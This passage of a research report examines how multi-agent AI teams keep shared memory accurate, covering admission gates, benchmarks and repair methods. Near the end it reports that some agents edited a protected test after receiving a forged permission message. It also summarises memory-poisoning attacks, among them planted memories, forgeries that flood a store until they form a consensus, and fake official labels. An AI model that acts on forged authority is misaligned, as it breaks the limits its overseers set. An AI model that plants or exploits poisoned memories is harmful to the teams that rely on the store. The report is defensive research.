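The latest claim may still be false. In one benchmark question, an earlier memory entry correctly lists the filmmaker Cédric Klapisch as a citizen of France, and a later one lists him as a citizen of Malaysia. The benchmark counts the later entry as correct, so MemTxn scores a point for answering "Malaysia".

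Following the latest entry also did not help much when a question depended on several facts. With GPT-5.4, MemTxn scored 15% on questions that needed a chain of facts, compared with 6% for the ordinary search method it replaced. On questions that needed a single fact, the scores were 84% and 59%.

MemTxn admits a proposed value only if the cited passage appears in the source and contains every significant word of the value in the same order. In a test on material from 12 source items, this rule accepted all 60 supported values and rejected all 179 altered ones. The best alternative wrongly accepted 49 of the altered values.

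The rule is well suited to catching the alterations, which were inserted negations, substituted words and reordered words, but it would not catch a deletion. If the source says "returns not accepted after 30 days", the value "returns accepted after 30 days" would pass because all its words appear in the source in the same order. The rule would also reject a correct paraphrase or any conclusion an agent had derived, such as "version 2.3 is ready to ship", so it suits facts copied from documents better than agents' own findings.

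Before each update, MemTxn saves a list of which version of every fact is current. If the update goes wrong, it restores the whole list. Cui and colleagues tested this by damaging stored histories in four ways, including leaving updates only partly saved, and then reopening the database. In the hardest setting, with 64 current facts and damage to 16 of them, MemTxn restored the correct state in all 272 runs. For two of the four kinds of damage, a simpler method that restored only the fact named in the update failed in all 136 runs.

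Restoring an earlier version requires no dependency graph, so it is attractive where agents keep poor records. But restoring last week's list would also undo every good update made since. It therefore suits damage that someone notices at once, while a false fact discovered a month later needs the more selective repair in MemTX. MemTxn also needs something else to detect the fault, and its guarantees do not cover several agents writing at the same time.

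### Dependency records in a live service

Margalit and colleagues tested whether MemClaw, their own commercial service, could preserve the links that repair depends on. They wrote 50 chains of four entries, each chain recording an observation about an incident, a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix had worked. Every entry after the first named the one before it. They could later follow all 50 chains from the last entry back to the first, with the correct writer at each step. Half of the lookups took under 0.3 seconds.

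The chains were complete only when the researchers wrote fewer than ten entries a second, the service's limit. In earlier, faster runs, the service rejected some entries, and the rest of those chains was lost. A busy team could lose links in the same way.

The test program also declared every link, which agents often fail to do, and it followed the links backward from a conclusion to its origin. Repair has to follow them forward, from a false fact to everything built on it, so the store needs an index of dependents or a search through all later entries.

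Replacing outdated facts worked less reliably because of the duplicate filter described earlier. MemClaw detected the contradiction in 98 of the 200 attempts. The researchers recommend checking for contradictions before duplicates, or making the filter more lenient for entries that state a subject, an attribute and a value separately.

Detection also took up to about six seconds after the new entry was saved, and an agent could act on the old value during that time. MemTX's gate on irreversible actions is meant to close this kind of gap.

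The tests also uncovered a security flaw that let an agent read an entry if it had the entry's identifier, even when the entry belonged to a group the agent had no right to see. A dependency graph makes this more serious because its links consist of such identifiers. The operators fixed the flaw the day after the main tests, and in a follow-up test the service refused all 36 unauthorized attempts.

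## Can a gate stop false claims without stopping true ones?

Repairing a knowledge store takes work and cannot recover a refund already paid because of a false claim, so teams would rather keep false claims out. But most gates that do this also reject many true claims. Designers who require outside checks accept that loss and exclude any claim a program cannot test. Others admit claims provisionally, which lets in more false ones, and rely on repairing the store later. The choice depends largely on how accurately a gate can separate true claims from false ones.

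### Why a better rule may not be enough

If a true claim and a false one arrive with the same evidence, a gate has to treat them alike.

Suppose 60% of true claims and 10% of false claims cite an official document, and the gate has no other information about a claim. If it admits only claims that cite one, its true-admission rate *T* is 60% and its false-admission rate *F* is 10%. To admit more true claims, it must admit some claims that don't cite a document, and 90% of false claims are in that group.

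More generally, let *g*(*e*) be the probability that the gate admits a claim with evidence *e*. Then

*T* − *F* = Σ *g*(*e*) × [P(*e* | true) − P(*e* | false)]

where the sum covers every kind of evidence a claim can have. The gap is largest when the gate admits exactly those claims whose evidence is more common among true claims than among false ones. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance, and in the example it is 50 percentage points. A good rule can reach the limit, but only new evidence, such as a fresh run of the test suite, can raise it.

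### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

The Correlated Promotion Benchmark, published by Li and colleagues in September 2026, tests this question most directly. It is a benchmark of shared memory, and "promotion" is their word for admission. In its main part, six agents share a store for six rounds. In each round, agents receive documents, read the stored facts and propose claims, and a gate decides which claims to admit. A separate reader then answers a question from the store alone.

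All the content is fictional, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The researchers also fix in advance which documents are true and which copy one another. In one scenario, one agent receives a web page saying that the Croften county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head, while another receives a web page naming Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives an official record that confirms Kyle's appointment.

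The researchers ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. Sixty involve conflicting reports, a fact that may or may not be corroborated, or a fact that needs earlier context. In the other 40, one agent receives two documents at once, and the second either copies the first or supports it independently.

The benchmark has four main measures:

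- **Damage** counts how often the reader consulted the store while a false fact was available there. The results give it as a share of the damage with no gate.
- **False and true admissions** are the shares of false and true claims that the gate admitted.
- **Adoption** is the share of configurations in which the reader gave the false answer.
- **Correctness** is the share in which the reader gave the true answer, among configurations that had one.

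Apart from admitting everything or nothing, the main comparison covered four kinds of gate:

- The **source-type rule** admits a claim if a recent, authoritative source supports it and nothing contradicts it. The label on the document determines whether it counts as authoritative.
- The **majority vote** admits a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. Despite the name, one source is enough.
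- The **AI judge** reads the claim, its sources and the stored facts, then chooses an action. Each team's judge ran on the same model as its agents.
- The **independence rules** are a vote that requires two sources after grouping near-identical texts, the DEPEN algorithm for detecting copies, and Qi and colleagues' rule of sending correlated support to review.

### Results for each gate

The table shows the range across the four models, with the two-source vote in the last row. The other two independence rules produced identical decisions with the three open models and similar ones with Claude.

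| Gate | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Adoption | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| AI judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |

The source-type rule worked best. Compared with having no gate, it cut false answers by more than three quarters and damage by 85% to 89%. It also lowered correct answers by 2 points with Qwen, 3 with Llama, 13 with Claude and 19 with Gemma.

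Its correctness, though, was 90% in scenarios where a fact eventually had an official record behind it and zero in those that needed earlier context. All the false claims it admitted came from one group of ten configurations, in which the researchers had labeled a false document as official. The 12–16% rate therefore mostly reflects how many such cases the benchmark contains. In a real store, it would depend on how often authoritative sources are wrong.

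With every model, the independence rules rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 configurations without paired documents, they admitted no claims. In some of those scenarios, another agent held independent corroboration, but it did not count, probably because the rules checked only the sources each claim cited. GovMem, Qi and colleagues' full system, first merges similar observations from different agents, so it might have found the second source.

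The majority vote refused none of the false claims from Qwen's agents but 89% of those from Llama's. The outcome depended on how the agents reported their evidence. Qwen's agents cited a source for nearly everything, while most of Llama's false claims were restatements without a citation.

AI judges also varied. Qwen's judge admitted everything, and Gemma's admitted nearly everything. Llama's admitted about a third of the false claims and about a third of the true ones, which is no better than choosing at random. Claude's judge admitted 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones.

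Claude did better when it judged claims from Qwen's agents. In the 60 configurations without paired documents, the number of false claims entering the store fell from 33 with no gate to 17 with Claude as judge, and the number of true ones fell from 45 to 34. When Claude judged its own model's agents on the same scenarios, false claims fell only from 28 to 24, while true ones fell from 119 to 54. These comparisons are rough because different claims reached the judge in each run, but they suggest that a capable judge may be poor at filtering claims from agents that run on the same model.

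### Why one admission is enough

A low false-admission rate can give little protection if agents propose the same false claim many times. With Llama agents, the majority vote admitted only 65 of 604 false claims, but damage was still 98% of the level with no gate, because a single admitted copy exposes every later reader to the claim.

The same holds for true claims. With Llama's agents, the source-type rule admitted only 13% of them, yet the reader answered correctly almost as often as without a gate. Most of the refused claims repeated something the store already held. A team should therefore count the distinct falsehoods a gate admits and the distinct truths it keeps out, as well as measuring the shares of false and true claims it admits.

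Once a false fact was in the store, the reader usually repeated it. Li and colleagues examined 553 cases in which the store held exactly one false fact and no competing true one. The reader gave the false answer in 97% to 99% of them, depending on the model, partly because its instructions described the store as "vetted" and barred it from using anything else. When no claim had entered the store, the reader always answered "unknown".

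A competing true fact made the reader much less likely to give only the false answer. In 160 cases with one false fact and at least one true one, the reader gave only the false answer 15% of the time. It gave both answers in another 46 of those cases. Counting these, the false answer appeared in 60% of cases with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Claude. The protection weakened as false facts accumulated. When the store held three or more, the reader gave only the false answer 42% of the time, though there were just 24 such cases.

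This is another reason for a gate not to refuse a correction just because it contradicts the store. A reader that sees both claims, as de Kleer's system would allow, has a chance to notice the conflict. But all the evidence for this protection comes from scenarios in which an official record later confirmed the true claim.

### Copies, labels and truth

In the original 40 configurations with paired documents, every false claim came with a copy of its source and every true claim came with independent support. A gate that detected copying perfectly would therefore appear to detect falsehood. To separate copying from falsehood, Li and colleagues added true claims supported only by copies and false claims with independent support.

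They tested two more gates. One groups sources by meaning, treating two documents as copies if a language model classifies each as implying the other. The other, called the lineage oracle, is told exactly which documents copy which. No real gate could have this information in full, so the oracle's results are an upper limit on what copy detection could achieve.

Each cell gives the share of configurations in which the gate admitted the claim when it was false, then when it was true.

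| Gate | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Independent source with official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% / 90% | 90% / 95% | 95% / 97% |
| AI judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Source-type rule | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Two independent sources | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Copies grouped by meaning | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Lineage oracle | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

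The two figures are close in most cells, so a claim's truth made little difference to whether the gates accepted it. The gates responded to the form of the evidence. The largest gap, between 72% and 100%, comes partly from averaging over different sets of models.

As with copied news articles, a reworded copy can get past a gate that compares text. The two-source vote rejected every exact copy but usually counted a reworded copy as a second source. Grouping statements by meaning fixed most of these errors. This method might do worse outside the benchmark, because the statements of two honest witnesses who report the same thing also imply each other, and the gate would count the witnesses as one source.

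The source-type rule fails when a false claim carries an official label. When a reworded copy of a false claim was labeled as web text, the rule refused it, and no reader gave the false answer. When the label was changed to an official register, 70% of readers gave the false answer. An attacker who can set the label can therefore get false claims through the gate, and a program that assigns the wrong label can let them through by accident.

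The label also has to stay attached to the claim. Agents often merge and rewrite stored entries, and a rewritten entry may keep the statement but omit that it came from an unconfirmed web page. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) benchmarks this loss by comparing "washed" entries, which drop the condition attached to the source, with entries that keep it.

Even with perfect information about copying, the lineage oracle rejected every claim that rested only on copies, including the true ones, and admitted 95% of false claims with independent support. The benchmark supplied a shared mistake for each of these false claims, so the result shows that such claims get through but not how common they are.

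### Mem0 and A-MemGuard

Li and colleagues also ran parts of two published systems in their benchmark. One was a widely used memory layer that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mem0*. A language model uses a summary of the conversation and the latest messages to extract facts worth remembering from each new exchange. For each fact, the system finds the most similar stored memories (ten in the original experiments). The model then chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing.

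This process keeps the store tidy, but no step checks whether the new fact is true, so a false one can cause the delete operation to remove a correct memory.

In the benchmark, Mem0 merged 5% to 86% of the admitted claims into existing memories, often folding a false claim into a memory that was already false. Without a separate gate, 50% to 62% of Mem0 stores held a false fact at the end, almost the same as for a plain store. Readers gave false answers 32% to 51% of the time with Mem0 and 32% to 47% with a plain store. When the researchers put the source-type rule in front of Mem0, false answers fell to between 6% and 9%, and removing duplicates contributed nothing to that drop.

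Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed the other system, A-MemGuard, to catch planted memories that look harmless on their own, such as "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which helps an attacker only when a phishing email arrives. For each request, the system retrieves several related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. If the reasoning from one memory differs too much from the rest, the system discards that memory for the task and stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson. In its developers' own tests, A-MemGuard cut the success rate of attacks by over 95%.

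The benchmark instead used the check as a gate on new claims, comparing each one with its cited sources and the five closest facts in the store. The gate let through nearly all of the false claims because their sources supported them. With Claude, it was worse than no gate, since it blocked about a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

This is consistent with the earlier results, because Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are sound and only a few are malicious. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that breaks this assumption by flooding a store with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus and the check fails. A repeated honest mistake could have the same effect.

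### When agents cannot read the store

If false facts compound, agents that read the store should propose more false claims than agents that don't. Li and colleagues tested this without a gate in the 60 configurations that had no paired documents. They compared a version in which agents read the store as usual with one in which only the final reader could read it.

| | Claude: agents read | Claude: agents don't | Qwen: agents read | Qwen: agents don't |
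|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims per configuration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False claims admitted in total | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Reader gave the false answer | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

Claude's agents produced nearly four times as many claims when they could read the store, but only one more false claim entered it. The false claims came from the documents the researchers supplied, not from agents building on one another's mistakes.

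This is evidence against the idea that a shared store always multiplies falsehoods. It is much weaker evidence about the kinds of compounding described earlier. The agents mostly reported single facts from documents over six rounds, and the reader's question needed only one fact, so nobody had to combine five stored facts into a decision.

The result is also limited because the store had no gate. When a store admits everything, repetition doesn't affect whether a false claim gets in, but a gate that counts support could admit one because ten agents repeated it. Claude's agents declared that 189 of their claims rested on a stored fact, so such a gate would have had plenty of repetition to count. Li and colleagues did not test whether counting it would lead to more false admissions.

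Declarations are also an unreliable guide to what agents have copied, as MemTX's problem with unnamed sources showed. The Qwen agents had the same instruction to declare any stored fact they relied on, but they never declared one.

### Gates on a single agent's memory

Other researchers have tested gates on claims that one agent extracts from its own conversations. The agent's usual mistake is to misreport what someone said, so the evidence needed to catch the mistake exists.

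ConsistencyGate averages a model's ratings of how well the source supports a claim. It separated true claims from false ones better than most gates in the shared-store benchmark. Zhang and Li tested it with four models on two sets of real conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, with one detail changed in each false claim. The Qwen results appeared earlier, and the other models' false-admission rates are calculated from their contamination rates in the same way.

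| Model | LoCoMo: true admitted | LoCoMo: false admitted | MSC: true admitted | MSC: false admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58% | 30% | 93% | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 14% | 93% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52% | 22% | 95% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 16% | 93% | 44% |

The gate was stricter on LoCoMo because the prompt asked for explicit support, and speakers there often implied a fact or spread it over many messages. In MSC, where people stated facts about themselves directly, the gate admitted nearly all of the true claims, along with a third to almost two thirds of the false ones.

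The test was also easier than ordinary use. Before presenting the claims, Zhang and Li put the correct version of each fact into the memory that the gate consulted, so a changed detail contradicted something already stored. When an agent learns a fact for the first time, the memory has no correct version to compare it with.

On short, artificial texts with clear statements, the gate admitted every true claim and about 1% of false ones when it ran on Qwen. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper bound on the gate's performance. They recommend the gate for claims drawn from documents and tool outputs, where the supporting evidence is usually in one place.

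*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) used entries written by memory systems, with no errors planted in them. In one recorded conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. The memory system stored the claim that she is building the academy with that network's support. The conversation provides some basis for each part of this claim, but not for the combination.

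The conversation supported 313 of 391 such entries and did not support the other 78. Three models acted as gates in three settings. In the first, they saw only the passages that the memory writer had cited. In the second, they also saw other relevant passages from earlier in the conversation. In the third, they checked each part of the entry and the connections between the parts. Each cell gives the shares of unsupported and supported entries admitted, in that order.

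| Model | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history, part by part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85% / 90% | 81% / 90% | 77% / 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% / 84% | 77% / 97% | 59% / 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% / 95% | 90% / 97% | 88% / 97% |

The wider history helped the gates keep valid entries. The cited passages were insufficient for almost half of all entries, and additional passages from the wider history supplied the missing support for about 60% of those entries. The wider history did not reliably help the gates reject invalid entries. With no gate, 20% of the entries in the store would be unsupported. Part-by-part checking would lower this to 14% with Gemma, 17% with Qwen and 18% with Llama. If a decision rests on five entries with independent errors, the chance that all five are supported would rise from 33% to 48% at best.

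Adding checks can also make a gate reject most supported entries. Liu and Zhao took supported entries and had the gates check four additional true details. The share of entries admitted fell from 97% to 36% with Llama and from 93% to 3% with Gemma, though it barely changed with Qwen. When a gate requires every check to pass, each added check is another chance for the model to reject a good entry.

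Both errors made later answers fail more often. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing the memory raised it by 93 to 99 points on questions that needed it. These rates count wrong and missing answers equally, but in many teams a wrong answer is worse. An agent that knows it lacks a fact can look it up, while an agent with a false one may act on it, for example by issuing a refund.

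### Learning what to admit

A team can also train a gate on past decisions instead of writing a rule. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that scores each candidate on five qualities: likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. The gate admits the candidate if the weighted sum of its scores passes a threshold. Training on labeled examples sets the weights and the threshold.

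The gate admitted 97% of the candidates worth keeping in a test set of 225, and 42% of what it admitted was worth keeping. These figures imply that about 36 candidates were worth keeping and that the gate also admitted roughly a quarter of the rest. It admitted good candidates far more often than bad ones, but the labels indicate whether a candidate was useful, not whether it was true.

The type of content mattered most. A stated preference usually deserves a place in memory and a passing mood does not, and a gate can detect that difference from the sentence alone. Removing the score for how well the conversation supports a claim made little difference. Zhang and colleagues measure support by word overlap. "Alice graduated in 2015" scores 0.75 out of 1 against a source that reads "Alice graduated in 2012" because three of the four words match, even though the year is wrong.

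Learned gates may also suit shared stores. In a separate part of the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, Li and colleagues tested gates on 400 fixed cases. Two simple trained models chose the correct action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best handwritten rule. "Correct" mostly means that the gate required two independent sources, so the models may have learned the benchmark's own rule. They also needed to see all the evidence in a case at once, which a gate on a running team could not do.

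Another option is to train the agent that writes the claims. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score every memory update on whether it keeps the important new information, preserves valid old entries and adds nothing unsupported. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to write updates that score higher. Compared with the best rival system on each measure, this cut omissions by 40%, corrupted entries by 79% and invented content by 50%.

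If agents propose fewer false claims, the store will contain fewer errors even without a stricter gate. In the earlier example with 30% false claims and a false-admission rate of 20%, halving the share of false proposals lowers the store error rate from 9% to 4% without causing the gate to refuse a larger share of true claims. However, the method compares an update only with the new text and the old memory, so it teaches agents to report their sources faithfully even when the sources are wrong.

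### What would settle the question

The Correlated Promotion Benchmark shows how different gates fail, but not how often they would fail in a working team. Its facts are invented, so neither agents nor readers can use background knowledge to spot an error. Three of its four models are small, and the researchers switched off their reasoning. Each copy test has only ten configurations per model. Claude Opus 5 decided which claims were false. Two people labeled a sample of 120 claims without seeing its answers, and they agreed with it 87% and 88% of the time.

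The benchmark also gives cautious gates little chance to succeed. A gate can request more evidence, but the benchmark never supplies any, so the request has the same effect on the store as a refusal. A gate in real use could rerun a test or ask a person. None of the tested gates retracted anything, so all 1,695 false facts that entered the stores stayed there.

A more decisive experiment would use claims from real agent work whose truth someone can check later, such as whether a software fix kept working. It would separately vary the truth of the claim, the independence of its sources, their labels and the wording, so that no gate could succeed by relying on a pattern in the test. A gate that requested evidence would receive the result of an actual check, and each request would take time. The researchers would then compare gates that admit the same share of true claims and require the same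 amount of review.

The agents would also need to work long enough to build on one another's results. Running each gate twice, with and without agents' access to the store, would measure compounding directly. If a gate that counts support let in more false claims when agents had access, repetition would be helping errors get through.

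## Should a later agent trust a stored fact or check it again?

Stored facts can be false or out of date, so an agent that reads one has to decide whether to rely on it or check it first.

Agents store facts so that later agents can rely on them. Shub Argha, an engineer at the software company Arcade.dev, describes a demonstration in which a coding agent needed 30 turns and $1.31 to explore a repository before it could answer a question. It left notes, and a second agent that read them answered in 5 turns for $0.16. This is a vendor's demonstration, and Argha acknowledges that the savings vary by model. Still, if the second agent had repeated the exploration to check the notes, it would have saved nothing.

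### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a fact is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on it if it is, and *c* the cost of checking it. A check is worthwhile when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*

Suppose one agent is looking for the file that holds a program's logging settings, and another is about to release version 2.3 because the store lists that version's tests as passing.

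| Decision | Cost of checking | Cost of a wrong fact | Check if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the logging file | 10 seconds | 1 minute of searching | 17% |
| Release version 2.3 | 30 minutes to rerun the tests | 40 hours of repairs | 1.25% |

With the gate from the earlier example that admits 20% of false claims, about 9% of stored facts are wrong. At that rate, the agent looking for the logging file should trust the store, and the agent preparing the release should rerun the tests. The stricter gate, which admits 2% of false claims, lowers the error rate to about 0.9%, just below the threshold for rerunning the tests. A better gate therefore saves work later, but nobody knows these numbers precisely, so a careful team would rerun the tests anyway when the error rate is this close to the threshold. The low threshold for serious mistakes is also why MemTX has an extra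 gate for irreversible actions.

Three things change the calculation:

- **Quality of the check.** If a check finds only a share *d* of errors, its expected benefit is *dpL*. Rerunning the tests with the same settings that skipped half of them would find almost nothing.
- **Age.** If 1% of facts about file locations go out of date each day, an entry that starts with a 9% chance of being wrong reaches the 17% threshold after about nine days.
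- **Other readers.** If three agents need the logging settings and the first one records its check, the threshold for that check falls from 17% to about 6%. An agent that considers only its own task will check too little.

### GitHub's checks at the moment of use

In GitHub's Copilot memory, an agent checks a stored entry just before using it by opening the lines of code the entry cites. This takes a few file reads and added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. GitHub chose this over running a separate service to merge duplicates, settle conflicts and remove stale entries, which it expected to be complex and expensive at its scale.

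If the code contradicts the entry, the agent has instructions to store a corrected version. If the code supports a useful entry, the agent stores it again with a new date, so later readers benefit from the check. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), individual subscribers now get this memory unless they turn it off.

GitHub tested the checks by planting entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently noticed and corrected them, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. These errors were also easy to find, and an entry that draws a wrong conclusion from real, relevant lines would be a harder test.

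In another test, GitHub filled the memory with more entries than usual from abandoned versions of the code. Copilot's code review still had 3% higher precision and 4% higher recall with the memory than without it.

### TRACE: checking what changed while an agent was away

A citation is less useful when a fact becomes outdated without anyone contradicting it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem, which checks an agent's memories when the agent returns to a team after an absence.

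In their example, an agent planning a family trip leaves with three facts: the family has a room at the Sunrise Hotel, the train departs at 9:00, and a driver should pick them up from the Sunrise at 8:00. While the agent is away, its teammates move the booking to the Riverside Hotel and learn that the train now leaves at 9:30. They have not yet confirmed a new pickup. When the agent returns, TRACE goes through these stages:

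1. **Combine the records.** TRACE saved what the agent could see when it left. It now adds everything the team recorded since.
2. **Remove what the team replaced.** The old hotel booking and the old train time go.
3. **Look for indirect conflicts.** A language model scans for later events that might undermine an old fact, and a separate check decides whether each one does. Here the pickup from the Sunrise goes, because the family is no longer staying there.
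4. **Apply four tests to each remaining item.** The agent must have permission to see it, it must still be in force, it must apply to the current task, and it must have a traceable source.
5. **Check for gaps.** The agent needs a confirmed pickup to finish the plan, and there is none. TRACE therefore either makes the agent wait or starts it with an empty memory.
6. **Release the memories.** Once a teammate confirms an 8:30 pickup from the Riverside, TRACE gives the agent a signed set of current facts. The agent also regains any private notes tied to those facts.

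The fifth stage withholds useful information by design. Until someone confirms the pickup, the agent does not receive the new hotel or the new train time either, though both are correct. The rule seems to help on balance, since removing it lowered TRACE's score on the main test from 52% to 47%.

That test was STALE Type II, a set of 200 long conversation histories in which a later event indirectly makes an earlier fact obsolete. In one, a user who is always asleep by 10:30 p.m. takes an evening job and starts getting home after midnight. The landlord then offers $100 off the rent for locking a gate at 10:15 every night. With ordinary retrieval, the agent knew the bedtime had changed but missed the conflict with the offer, whereas with TRACE it advised against signing.

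Another test used Xu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The agent returned with an old answer after its teammates had produced a new one, and only one of the two was valid. The table shows the results of both tests.

| Model | STALE score: TRACE | STALE score: best of five alternatives | Valid answers kept | Invalid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52% | 30% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
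| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54% | 27% | 92.6% | 98.4% |

TRACE wrongly withheld the valid answer in 1.7% to 7.4% of cases. That loss is small, but the test does not show that keeping the valid answers helped. Agents that started with an empty memory still answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, and with two of the three models they did better than agents with TRACE. The researchers had kept only questions that the agent or most of its teammates could already answer, so the agents hardly needed a memory.

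TRACE did not help consistently on a third benchmark, Memora, where the conversations state updates openly. When Xiong and colleagues added TRACE to four other memory systems for this test, agents avoided outdated information 0.4 to 6.4 percentage points more often, but their use of valid information fell by up to 3 points.

TRACE can also miss a conflict. One user had preferred familiar destinations but later started exploring new neighborhoods without a plan. TRACE did not connect the two facts, and the agent kept recommending repeat visits.

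In a smaller comparison on 60 of the STALE histories, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per history, 2.3 times as many as simpler methods. CUPMem, which looks for outdated facts whenever new information arrives, scored 81% against TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. A team whose agents often leave and return might still prefer CUPMem, because all the agents could use the updated store, whereas TRACE has to check again for each agent.

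TRACE's score in this comparison fell from 73% for agents that left early in the history to 43% for those that left late. The drop may be because agents that left late had more old memories to check. Xiong and colleagues attribute it to longer absences, but every agent returned at the end, so those that left late were away for less time.

### Agents that checked one another's work

GitHub and TRACE build the check into the system. Otherwise, an agent has to decide for itself whether to check a fact, and it can do so only if it has a source outside the store. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, readers had only the store, and they almost always repeated a false fact when nothing in the store contradicted it.

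Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, observed agents that could check elsewhere. Teams of three shared a code repository and a message board. Each task contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were told not to change the tests. Some teams consisted of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and others combined Sol with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Seven teams ran in each of six set-ups, for 42 runs in all.

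The agents typically checked a posted diagnosis before acting on it. In one run, Sol posted the line where the test contradicted the code. Claude looked at the code, confirmed the problem, told the others not to edit the test, and reported it to a human. Gemini then checked the same files before finishing.

Zhang gives no figure for how often agents skipped the check. In nine of the 42 runs, the team never diagnosed the contradiction, so there was no correct diagnosis to check. Mixed teams diagnosed it in 19 of 21 runs and Sol-only teams in 14 of 21, a difference that could be due to chance.

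Checking was sensible here under the recheck rule, because opening a file takes one step and a wrong repair can waste many steps. But Zhang did not plant any false messages, so the runs do not show how often the checks would have caught one.

Agents were less careful with a claim they could not verify in the code. In separate tests, Zhang gave agents working alone a message with forged permission to edit the protected test. Claude never edited it. Gemini edited it in one of five runs under one set of instructions, and Sol did in two of seven runs with a full set of tools. In one of those two runs, Sol looked up the official repair and verified it, but then accepted the forged permission.

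### Old constraints that nobody checks

Agents behaved quite differently when facts were older and looked settled, and the number of checks was limited. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave an agent six one-line memories about a business. One was that a targeted discount had driven customers away and that the company must not use it again. That finding had been withdrawn in a newer record, but the memory still contained the old version. The agent could look up the sources of two of the six memories before a competitor cut its prices and the discount became tempting.

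In the main experiment, with six Claude and GPT models, agents looked up the source of the prohibition only 20% of the time. Choosing two memories at random would have included it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition with neutral text, agents looked up the same memory's source 67% of the time. The agents apparently treated the stated prohibition as settled.

When the prohibition was out of date, agents still followed it in 116 of 150 runs (77%). They went wrong almost entirely in choosing what to check. All 32 agents that looked up the source made the decision the newer record supported, as did only 2 of the 118 that didn't look it up. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show agents that source, 145 of 150 followed the newer record. Across ten models from other developers, the same change raised the number that followed the newer record from 92 to 247 out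 of 250.

With more lookups available, agents eventually reached the prohibition:

| Lookups allowed | Agents that checked the prohibition | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

A busy agent that reads hundreds of entries is closer to the top of this table than the bottom. If all six memories are equally likely to be wrong and take the same effort to check, the recheck rule suggests that the agent should check the ones that would change its decision.

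Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions they were considering. With two lookups, this instruction raised the number of agents that followed the newer record from 16 to all 150. Showing the date of each memory's latest source record made no measurable difference. Three of the six memories had newer records, so the dates could not show which change mattered.

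The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because in this test the outdated memory also limited the tempting action. Nakayashiki wrote that memory, so the experiments do not show how often real stores contain outdated ones.

A false prohibition, like a false dead end in research, can last longer than other errors because agents avoid the action that would expose it. A team could give stored prohibitions an expiry date, or occasionally assign an agent to retry a prohibited action.

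### Confident wording and warnings

Storing a guess can make it look like a finding. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes an agent that reads half a conversation, concludes that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves a note saying so, which nobody checks. Four days later, another agent asks about the customer, and the store returns the note with a record number and a timestamp, as if it came from a customer database.

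*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents responded to how confidently a memory was worded, whatever its source, and ignored a label about its status. When told to distrust their memories, they gave up on deciding instead of separating good memories from bad ones. The paper recommends keeping the original wording, such as "probably on the enterprise plan", and adding a second source where agents overlook the hedge.

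Argha's conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, describes a system that adds a notice to stored text, warning that another agent wrote it and that it may be out of date. In controlled testing, this reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha's published summary does not define that kind of contamination or give the models, the number of tests or the method, so the result is hard to compare with others. Some types of attack still work, according to the summary.

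Even if the figure is right, the remaining risk is large. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) called the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". If a planted instruction has an independent one-in-three chance of influencing each agent, it has an 87% chance of influencing at least one of five.

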